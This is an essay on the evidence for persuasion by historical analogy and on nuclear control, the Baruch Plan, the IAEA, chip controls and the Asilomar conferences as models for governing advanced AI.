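Peace campaigners often tell people in one conflict how another conflict ended. *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes* (Shulman, Reifen-Tagar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this on Jewish Israelis in four experiments. Participants watched a three-minute film about either the conflict in Northern Ireland and the agreement that ended it, or tourism there. Neither film mentioned Israel. Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

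| Experiment | People | Belief that conflicts can change: tourism film, then peace film | Support for compromise: tourism film, then peace film |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2021 | 178 | 4.45, 5.05 | 2.89, 3.46 |
| February 2022 | 440 | 4.38, 4.86 | 4.48, 4.41 |
| May 2022 | 473 | 4.41, 4.77 | 4.14, 4.58 |
| August 2024 | 408 | 4.29, 4.85 | 4.02, 4.22 |

In all four experiments, the peace film made people more likely to believe that conflicts can change. It reliably increased support for compromise in only two of them, the first and the third. The first experiment measured support for only two concessions, dividing Jerusalem and withdrawing to the 1967 borders, while the later experiments used ten questions. The film did not make people more hopeful about peace, improve their attitudes towards Palestinians or make them more willing to join peace activism. Viewers found it reasonably interesting,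 rating it around 5 out of 7 in the last three experiments.

People therefore learned that one long conflict had ended, which is what the film could show. This is close to proof that such conflicts can end. A story about fission may similarly persuade people that a technology can arrive after experts have dismissed it, without changing their views on regulating AI.

The film's effect also depended on participants' political views. In the second and third experiments, it made left-wing and centrist participants more likely to believe that conflicts can change, but had no such effect on right-wing participants, the group a peace campaigner would most want to persuade.

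Shulman and colleagues expected the film to work better if someone pointed out the comparison. In the third experiment, another group first read an invented article in which a rabbi who had visited Northern Ireland drew lessons from it for Israel. Their support for compromise averaged 4.21, close to the 4.14 of those who watched the tourism film. In the fourth, another group read a short introduction saying that people often compare the two conflicts. Their belief that conflicts can change averaged 4.57, about halfway between the averages of the other two groups. Shulman and colleagues concluded that stating the comparison at the outset generally does not work.

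That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The group that read the introduction did not differ reliably from the group that saw only the peace film, and the two groups' support for compromise was almost the same (4.19 and 4.22). On another question, people who had heard the comparison in advance were just as likely as the others to say the film had made them re-evaluate their beliefs. The experiments show only that announcing the comparison had no detectable benefit. On this evidence, leaving AI out of the competition entry about Rutherford and Fermi does not weaken it, provided readers know what the entry is for.

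One possible explanation is that people become defensive when they can see what a speaker wants them to conclude. But participants in Shulman and colleagues' third experiment averaged only 2.06 out of 7 when asked whether they felt angry or manipulated. Another possibility is that people learn less about Northern Ireland if they are thinking about Israel at the same time.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

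The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal wild beast or virus. For the beast, people suggested hunting it down and caging or killing it. For the virus, they suggested finding its source, developing a vaccine and teaching residents better hygiene.

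Other participants then read one of two versions of a report about crime in the invented city of Addison, identical except that one called crime a beast and the other called it a virus. Those who read "beast" were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to suggest enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences. But most people who read "virus" also preferred enforcement, as Maas points out in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*.

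Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them. In four further experiments, published in 2013 as *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found an effect even on people who could not remember which metaphor they had read. Similarly, Gilovich found that students followed a comparison they had not noticed.

Gerard Steen and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in the four experiments they describe in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version of the report with no metaphor, removed other phrases that might have supported the metaphor, and in two experiments asked for people's preferences before they read anything. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whether the report called crime a beast, a virus or neither. The earlier experiments had no neutral version, so they could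 not separate the effect of the metaphor from the effect of reading about crime, though this alone would not explain a difference between the beast and virus groups.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion about crime had changed since the first experiments, so the materials needed updating. They ran three new surveys of current opinion, then two more experiments, and again found that the metaphor had an influence. Their reply is reasonable, but a campaigner can't rely on an effect that disappears when opinion or wording changes.

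Reviews that combine many experiments also find small effects. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard calculated an average correlation of 0.07 between the use of a metaphor and persuasion, which means that metaphor use explained about half of one per cent of the variation in people's attitudes. The correlation rose to about 0.4 in the most favourable conditions, such as a single new metaphor early in a message about a familiar subject. Most people are not familiar with advanced AI, and the comparison with the bomb is no longer new. Stephanie Van Stee's 2018 review also found a small average advantage for metaphors over literal language.

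Writers on AI policy sometimes assume that metaphors are much more persuasive than experiments have shown. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) sorts political metaphors into 49 types and calls well-chosen ones "highly persuasive", citing older experiments that include the crime studies. The classification may help describe how people talk about AI, but those experiments do not justify expecting a large effect from any of these types.

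### Comparisons for new technologies

In *Like artificial trees?* (2015), Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon tested how comparisons with nature affect support for geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counteract global warming. Few people had heard of the technology. Its supporters sometimes call machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air "artificial trees", or compare spraying particles into the upper atmosphere with the cooling effect of a volcano. Corner and Pidgeon gave 412 people in Britain descriptions of geoengineering with or without such comparisons. Those who read the comparisons were more likely to support geoengineering.

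The comparisons added no evidence that the machines would be safe. A tree and a carbon-capture machine both remove carbon dioxide, but people also think of trees as pleasant and harmless, and the machine need not be either. Comparing AI with the bomb may have the opposite effect, because it can provoke dread as well as make the speaker's intended point about experts or treaties.

Claudia Schwarz-Plaschg's *Nanotechnology is like…* (2018) examines how people compared nanotechnology with other things in public discussions, where they could argue with a description in a way that people answering a survey cannot. Citizens and experts used comparisons to make their own points, resisted comparisons they found misleading, and sometimes reversed one to support the opposite conclusion. A comparison with asbestos is easy to reverse, since one person can cite it as a warning and another can reply that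 governments did eventually ban it.

These discussions give a reason to doubt that effects found in one-sided surveys would survive a public argument. A seven-point gain from a comparison that nobody answers may disappear once an opponent uses the same comparison to argue the other side. But the discussions are not a controlled experiment, and they cannot show how many people changed their minds.

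### Comparing one risk with another

Companies and officials have long tried to reassure people by comparing an unfamiliar risk with a familiar one. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for chemical plant managers that ranked risk comparisons by how acceptable the public would find them. They put three kinds at the top: comparing the same risk at two different times, comparing it with an official standard, and comparing different estimates of it. They put comparisons with unrelated risks, such as smoking, driving or lightning, at the bottom.

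The advice was plausible and came from leading specialists. Emilie Roth and colleagues tested it in *What do we know about making risk comparisons?* (1990). They took 14 sample statements from the manual and asked four groups of people how acceptable each one was. The groups' ratings did not correlate with the manual's ranking.

This result means that nobody should treat the ranking as established, but it does not show that people welcome every comparison. Participants were judging statements about a plant outside their neighbourhood, from a manager they had no reason to distrust. People who live beside a real plant might react quite differently. A comparison between AI and the atomic bomb would belong near the bottom of the manual's list, since the two risks are unrelated, but we can't infer from that low rank that audiences will object to it.

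People have good reasons to resent some comparisons. Suppose that a plant gives its neighbours a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, while driving gives them a one-in-10,000 chance. A manager who says that the plant is a hundred times safer than driving is correct, but also implies that the neighbours should accept the plant because they already accept the larger risk of driving. That follows only if the size of a risk is all that matters. The neighbours chose to drive, they benefit from it, and they can reduce the risk by driving more carefully. They did not choose the plant, its owners receive most of the profit, and its risk adds to the risk of driving. They may also wonder why the manager chose driving for the comparison.

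The comparison is irritating because the manager is treating acceptance of the plant as settled before the neighbours have discussed it. A manager would probably get a better reception by using the same figures to help them grasp how small one in a million is, and then asking what else worried them.

Historical comparisons can cause similar resentment. If a speaker answers a sceptic's objection by saying that Rutherford was confident too, the speaker likens the sceptic to Rutherford without addressing the objection. People who compare fear of AI with old panics about coffee do the reverse, likening a worried listener to a foolish king. Either comparison may please those who already agree, but it gives the other side a reason to stop listening.

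### Evidence about AI

None of these experiments isolates the effect of comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Research on metaphors for AI is growing quickly, but much of it catalogues what people say. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of studies published mainly in 2025, lists the language of AI safety among the subjects whose metaphors still haven't been analysed in detail.

According to the survey, the year-long study by Cheng and colleagues also found that Americans came to describe AI as warmer and more humanlike, but to see it as less competent. The warmth and competence implied by a person's metaphor helped predict whether that person trusted AI and was willing to use it, even after controlling for age and other demographics. As with Vietnam and Iraq, this does not show whether the metaphor or the attitude came first. Someone may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it.

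Survey questions about the danger of AI sometimes include a historical comparison. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". When the research group Rethink Priorities put this statement to American adults that year, a majority agreed. We can't tell how much the mention of nuclear war contributed, because that would require a second group to judge the same statement without it. People who agree that reducing the risk should be a priority may also still oppose specific measures such as a pause, a licence or a treaty.

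A better experiment would give everyone the same short account of how advanced AI might cause harm. One group would read nothing else, a second would also read a passage about fission, and a third would instead read an equally long passage on what AI researchers think today. The third group matters because of what Blair and colleagues found about experts. Without it, any effect of the fission story might come only from giving readers a reason. If the true effect were about seven percentage points, each group would need roughly 700 people for a good chance of detecting it.

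Researchers would need separate questions for attention, concern, understanding and policy views. They could measure attention by whether people chose to read more, and concern by how likely and how serious people thought the harm was. To test understanding, they would need to ask about AI itself, since a reader can remember Fermi's graphite and still be unable to say how an AI system might escape control. Policy questions should cover building AI faster as well as slowing it down, because a reader who has just learned that the Allies feared a German bomb might reasonably choose either.

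## Nuclear control and Asilomar as models for governing new technology

Evidence that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons does not by itself support governing it the same way. Equally serious dangers may need quite different treatment, as floods and fires do. Many people still reason that inspectors and treaties restrained the bomb, so they should restrain AI too.

Scientists often prefer a model from biology, the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where researchers wrote safety rules for their own experiments. The nuclear models have a much larger literature.

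### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

The political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed that literature in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz searched two databases of scholarly articles, a preprint server and the web for works in English, and then followed up their reference lists. A work qualified if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear case. Hatz left out works that did not examine a nuclear case closely enough, made no recommendations, or only wanted to extend existing law to military AI. That left 43, which fall into four problem areas:

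| Problem area | Nuclear history the studies use | One lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a technology | The years from fission to the first attempts at control | Don't postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will hold rivals back |
| International security | Deterrence and the arms race | Spending on safety can raise the risk if it leads developers to release immature systems sooner |
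| International institutions and agreements | The atomic agency and arms control treaties | Limit things that inspectors can check |
| Domestic safety regulation | Rules for nuclear power stations | Make developers show that risks are below a set limit |

Critics say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for such lessons. Hatz's main reply is that the comparison is useful even if the two are not closely alike. It provides concepts for describing rivalry between states, offers lessons about what will not work, and widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. Hatz adds that differences can even make the comparison more valuable.

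Nuclear strategy seems to offer useful concepts for thinking about AI, even where AI doesn't fit them. One is the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after any attack. Once a country has it, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being worth having. This difference is one reason an AI race might be harder to stop.

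The claim about cautionary lessons is only half right, because Hatz uses the term for two different inferences. In the first, a nuclear policy succeeded but would fail for AI because the two technologies differ in some way. This inference depends on the difference, but we have to know why the policy succeeded to see that the difference matters. In the second, a nuclear policy failed, and the writer infers that it would fail for AI too. That holds only if the same causes of failure are present for AI, so it depends on similarity just as much as copying a success does.

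An analogy can widen the range of policies people consider even when the two cases have almost nothing in common, but widening the range gives almost no support to any particular policy. Bad ideas enter the discussion along with good ones. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how people who wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race also came to consider preventive war. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to attack Soviet atomic plants with atomic weapons unless Moscow accepted the American plan for international control.

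Hatz's criteria also create a selection effect, because they would have excluded anyone who studied nuclear history carefully and concluded that it supported no recommendations for AI. The review therefore shows how people use the comparison when they find it useful, but not how often a careful comparison is useful.

### The Baruch Plan

The American plan that Eliot wanted to impose by force began as a report that consultants led by Oppenheimer gave the State Department in March 1946. The consultants assumed that inspection alone could not prevent cheating. They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still do peaceful research and run their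 own power stations.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech, which opens by offering the delegates a choice "between the quick and the dead". Baruch said a monopoly would make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant in other hands would be an "unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not have to work out its owners' intentions. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, so punishment had to be quick and no great power could be allowed to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

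Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and ten years later the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

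Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. One was that the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, and the United States could then withdraw, having learned a great deal and given up very little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that Washington was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before it decided whether to go on playing.

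Inspection was another obstacle, because the access inspectors needed to convince the Americans that there was no secret bomb programme would also have revealed bombing targets to them. Neither side was eager for a deal. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that the Russians used "axle grease where we use fine lubricating oils". Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily wanting an agreement.

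Baruch's long fight over the veto was largely beside the point. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, and other countries could go to war whatever the Security Council decided.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine main lessons, several about how governments make decisions. A radical plan can become official policy if a technology is spectacular enough and politics is already in crisis, but support for the plan can disappear within months. Some supporters will be cynics, and the plan may need their backing. Domestic politics can also distort the effort. President Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and soon regretted the choice. Meanwhile, atomic scientists spent more energy on whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme than on examining the plan for international control.

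The most common lesson drawn from the Baruch Plan for AI is that rivals will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead. This is plausible, but the plan is weaker evidence for it than it appears. If the plan would have failed even with fairer terms, its failure doesn't show how much fairness would help an AI treaty.

Other writers have drawn different lessons from the same failed negotiation, which is compatible with all of them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls on negotiators to make it politically easier for countries to give up some sovereignty. In the 1970s, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* presented the episode as a lesson for the next round of arms talks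 with the Soviet Union.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge the problem of having a single case, and recommend studying how the people involved formed their beliefs rather than relying on the outcome. This is a better use of the history. Groves, for example, was contemptuous of Soviet industry, and officials could make the same mistake about a rival's AI. They can recognise and guard against it whether or not the Baruch Plan could have succeeded.

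### An atomic agency for AI

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments accepted weaker international controls. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The Los Alamos National Laboratory regards these safeguards as part of the Baruch Plan's legacy, but unlike the authority the plan proposed, the IAEA does not own the world's uranium or run dangerous nuclear plants.

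In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence might eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Hatz cites ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model for AI, in the hope that a similar body could set safety standards, do technical research, inspect developers and help more countries benefit. Most also point out serious problems. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and AI may change faster than an international body can respond. Governments also lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima.

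A more basic difficulty is that the IAEA does a different job from the one many people want done for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, its inspectors help stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, but they do not control the arsenals of the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. The agency is therefore a reasonable precedent for limiting the spread of a dangerous technology that a few countries already have, but people who want to stop anyone from building superintelligence need something closer to the Baruch Plan.

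Proposals that name an institution as a model often obscure such differences. Maas points out that calling for an IAEA or a CERN for AI implicitly compares AI to whatever that institution deals with. The comparison then affects which problems seem to need international action and whether action seems feasible. "An IAEA for AI" suggests a dangerous material that inspectors can count, while "a CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, suggests a research project that countries can share.

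Counting works well when an instrument can tell a forbidden object from a permitted one. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can yet do this for AI models. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts on both sides of a treaty would accept. This is one reason many proposals focus on the computers that train a model instead of the model itself.

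### Uranium and computing chips

Advanced AI requires large numbers of specialised chips, as a bomb requires uranium or plutonium. Controlling chips could therefore be a way to control AI. The comparison holds in some respects and fails in others:

| | Uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | It gives off radiation, and enriching it takes large plants | They give off no telltale radiation, though big data centres need a lot of power |
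| Scarcity | Many countries have ore, but bomb-grade material is hard to make | A few companies dominate production |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Chips are hard to copy, but the models they train are easy to copy |
| Civilian use | Most power stations use uranium too weak for a bomb | The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one |

The case for controlling chips is that the other ingredients of AI are even harder to control. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Baker studied how inspectors verified nuclear treaties and concluded that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed, if the treaty dealt with hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes a bargain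 in which member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out.

Nuclear history is also a reason not to rely too much on such a chokepoint. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had too little high-grade uranium to build a bomb in the 1940s, and that using poorer ore would take a revolution in extraction techniques. The United States was secretly trying to buy up the world's best deposits. Soviet scientists still tested a bomb in 1949. A government that restricts chips today must likewise estimate how soon a rival could make its own, and is similarly tempted to underestimate the rival.

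A limit on chips can also become obsolete, unlike a limit on bomb material, because better algorithms let developers train the same model with fewer chips. The amount of material needed for a simple fission bomb stays within a fairly narrow range set by physics. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and that better methods halve the number every year. After five years it would need about 3,100, and an inspector looking for data centres of the original size would miss the smaller one.

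The most serious disanalogy is that a model's weights are easy to copy, so a thief can get a trained model without the chips used to train it. Running the model takes some chips, but usually far fewer than training it. Chip controls are therefore better suited to finding and delaying the largest training runs than to containing a finished model.

Civilian uses also make control harder. The planners of 1946 hoped to supply power stations with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a bomb. This turned out to be technically impossible, and Baruch warned in his speech that the public had overestimated it. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but they can't examine a chip in a similar way to learn what its owner is training. They would need records from the data centre, which its owner may consider trade secrets.

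### The Asilomar conference

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had a much smaller field to control, and most of them worked in it. Their concern began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes. He urged Berg to stop the work, and Mertz gave up the experiment.

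In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking researchers to suspend some kinds of recombinant DNA work. About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar the following February to decide whether to start again. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that most of the work should go ahead under one of four levels of containment:

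| Estimated risk | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, and no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and access for staff only |
| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, and bacteria that multiply poorly outside it |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, and thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

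The biologists put off a few experiments, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned the recommendations into rules for the research it paid for.

Berg and colleagues wanted protection to be "greater at the beginning", and thought many of the hazards might prove less serious than they feared. The NIH began to relax its rules substantially in 1979, and most of the work soon required only ordinary precautions. Recombinant DNA is now a routine laboratory technique.

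The original fear was therefore largely a false alarm, though one that did little harm. Biologists sensibly loosened the controls in stages and watched for problems, which gave them better evidence than people had when few computers failed at New Year 2000. Asilomar is a good precedent for starting with strict rules and relaxing them as evidence comes in. It is much less useful for predicting what happens when the evidence is alarming, because nobody found out whether the biologists would have accepted rules that became stricter every year.

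In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos describes three competing accounts of Asilomar: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of research, and a self-serving attempt by an elite to avoid regulation. Even Berg did not want to say whether he regretted raising the alarm, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and democracy, is the best-known critic of the Asilomar conference. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) summarises his argument that the public should help decide what a technology is for, instead of leaving the question to people who stand to profit from it. The biologists at Asilomar focused on laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the wider ethics of altering genes. Berg thought the conference succeeded because of this narrow focus, since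 the experts could do something about the risks they discussed. Both may be right, since four days is enough time to agree on laboratory precautions but not on whether anyone should redesign human beings.

Hurlbut's point about profit has good support. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and that Berg knew about it. The biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976. During the race to clone the gene for insulin, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules. Self-regulation came under strain as soon as there was serious money to be made, and AI companies already have that incentive.

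Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, adds that self-regulation gave scientists freedom in the short run but eventually "engendered reactive distrust". That claim is harder to establish. Blue and Hogan point out that scientists' assurances about containment failed to calm the public over genetically modified food in the 1990s, but people can distrust a company's food for reasons unrelated to the Asilomar conference twenty years earlier.

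### Asilomar again in 2017 and 2025

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to the same conference centre. The attendees produced the 23 voluntary Asilomar AI Principles. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

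Blue and Hogan are hostile to the whole enterprise, which they see as a way for industry to keep control of regulation. Their complaint that the principles are vague is fair. One principle is that exchanges between researchers and policymakers should be "constructive and healthy", while a biologist could learn from the 1975 statement which experiments required an air lock. Their claim that the conference focused on ways around regulation is less convincing, since one of the session questions they quote is about how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI.

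Berg and his fellow biologists called for a pause in their own field, and some of them had experiments to give up. The institute that published the 2023 letter, by contrast, trained no large models, and the companies that did train them continued.

In February 2025, about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. The meeting was about biotechnology, and AI was one of its five themes. Apparently in response to criticism of the 1975 conference, the organisers invited social scientists, artists, indigenous organisations and many young researchers. The meeting produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of participants.

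Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the two outcomes using speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into a rule. The 2025 entreaties asked others to act and did not commit their signatories to anything a regulator could enforce.

The two meetings differed in more than the number of people included, so wider participation may not be why the 2025 conference had less force. The biologists of 1975 had stopped work and wanted to resume, which they could do by agreeing on rules. In 2025 nobody was waiting for permission. The field had also grown, and its tools are now cheap and widespread. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that only a "very tiny number of people" did such work in 1975, so they could keep it more or less under control.

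The distinction between promising and asking is useful for describing efforts to slow AI development. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the American government to support ways of slowing it. OpenAI came closer to the biologists' pause that September, when it stopped training its most capable models, but it was only one company and it stopped for less than two weeks.

### A general-purpose technology in private hands

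The most common objection to nuclear models is that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. A country that gave up atomic bombs in 1946 would have lost military power but hardly any industry. Giving up AI would also mean losing tools that hospitals, banks and factories use. Another difference is ownership, since Truman could offer the atomic plants to an international authority because his government controlled them, whereas a president who made the same offer for AI would be giving away companies' property.

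One reply is that governments can control part of a general-purpose technology. Chemistry is useful almost everywhere, yet most countries have signed a treaty banning chemical weapons. Some studies in Hatz's review similarly propose limiting only particular military uses of AI, or only the largest training runs. This is a good answer to the claim that regulating AI must mean regulating all of it, but it works less well if the dangerous abilities come with the useful ones. A model that is good at finding faults in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them, and a treaty cannot easily ban one use without the other.

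Another defense of the nuclear analogy is that atomic energy, like AI, looked general-purpose at first. In 1946 many people expected it to provide cheap electricity, new medicines and better crops, which is why the Baruch Plan tried to control atomic energy without banning it. But most of those benefits had not yet arrived, so few businesses depended on them. AI already has a large industry and many customers, so the comparison with 1946 would have fit better ten years ago.

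Private ownership is a weaker objection to domestic regulation than to a treaty. Regulators already license privately owned nuclear power stations, airlines and drug factories. Several studies recommend the principle behind modern nuclear safety rules, that the operator must show a plant is safe enough before running it. Others suggest borrowing from nuclear liability law, which usually makes the operator responsible for an accident, requires insurance and caps the amount payable. The insurance would give AI companies a reason to be careful, though a cap would weaken that reason for the largest disasters.

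Hatz found the writers on domestic regulation more optimistic than the rest. They have some reason to be, since regulators have decades of experience with dangerous private industries. But a national regulator cannot license a company in another country. If strict rules at home let a foreign rival get ahead, the government will face pressure to relax them, whatever the evidence about safety.

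## How the atomic bomb precedent supports both restraint and racing

Fear of a foreign rival also led Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. He warned that a single uranium bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He suggested that Roosevelt secure a supply of uranium and appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists and help them raise money to speed up their experiments. He did not ask Roosevelt to stop anyone from building such a bomb. The letter ends with the news that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines.

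The letter had little effect on its own, and Einstein came to regret it. People now cite both the letter and the regret as lessons for AI. The US Department of Energy posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports that the columnist Thomas Friedman used the same comparison to urge the United States and China to regulate AI together. An opinion piece published by Common Dreams calls the Manhattan Project a "politically reckless" model for AI. But it also praises Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who became a whistleblower, for proposing a Manhattan Project that would build no weapons.

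### What leaders use an analogy for

*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) helps explain how one past case can produce such different advice. Khong, a political scientist, studied how American officials decided in 1965 to fight in Vietnam and concluded that they used analogies to answer six questions: what kind of situation they faced, what was at stake, what they should do, and, for each option, how likely it was to succeed, whether it was morally right, and what dangers it carried.

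In 1965, officials drew on three competing analogies for Vietnam. Those who compared it with Korea saw a communist North invading its southern neighbour, rather than a civil war. They readily concluded that American troops could save South Vietnam as they had saved South Korea, and that it was right to defend the victim of an invasion. They thought the main danger was China, which had entered the Korean War in 1950 when American forces approached its border.

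The comparison with Munich mainly made the stakes in Vietnam seem higher. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note President Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich." Johnson thought that if the United States did not fight in Vietnam, it would have to fight in Thailand. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, preferred the comparison with Dien Bien Phu, the base whose fall in 1954 ended France's war in Vietnam. Ball noted that the French had lost after seven years of fighting with about 250,000 experienced soldiers. He had also listed ways Vietnam differed from Korea, such as the lack of a United Nations mandate and of a stable government to defend. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered that the Americans were in a different position because the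 French had been a colonial power with a divided public.

Khong used interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents to test whether the analogies influenced Johnson's decision to fight or only helped him sell it. Officials used the analogies in secret meetings too, which they would have had little reason to do if the analogies had been only for the public. Khong also asked whether the analogies could explain the particular option that Johnson chose. In July 1965, Johnson raised the number of American troops from 75,000 to 125,000, but refused to call up the reserves or bomb the North much more heavily. Korea explains both the decision to fight and the restraint, since a larger attack might have brought China in again, while Munich explains only the decision to fight.

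This is better evidence than a collection of speeches, but it does not rule out the sceptic's view, because officials also need to persuade each other in private. Johnson also had reason to fear China without the Korean War, since China bordered North Vietnam. Khong's evidence makes it likely that the analogies influenced officials' thinking, but it does not show that Johnson would have chosen differently if nobody had mentioned them.

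### Three episodes with one name

The atomic bomb provides several source cases, because its history lasted for decades and people faced different problems at different times. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point mentions the Manhattan Project, the short American monopoly and the theory of deterrence as places where people look for lessons about superintelligence. Khong's questions have different answers depending on which episode a speaker has in mind:

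| Question | The wartime project, 1942–45 | The plans for international control, 1945–46 | Deterrence, from the 1950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of situation is it? | A race against an enemy | A danger to every country | A standoff between enemies |
| What is at stake? | The enemy may get the weapon first | An arms race may end in disaster | One country may dominate the others |
| What should we do? | Build it quickly | Agree on limits and inspect | Threaten anyone who tries to dominate |
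| Why might it work? | The project produced a bomb in about three years | Later treaties did limit weapons | No nuclear power has attacked another with nuclear weapons |
| Why is it right? | Hitler would have been worse | Nobody may gamble with everyone's lives | The threat prevents a war |
| What could go wrong? | The project may start a race | Somebody may cheat | Somebody may misread a threat |

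People can agree about the whole history of the bomb and still give opposite advice about AI, because some start from the parts of that history that support restraint and others from the parts that support racing. A high estimate of the stakes does not settle which side is right. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a country's power. Supporters of a treaty accept the same premise and want a treaty because of it.

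### The Manhattan Project as a model

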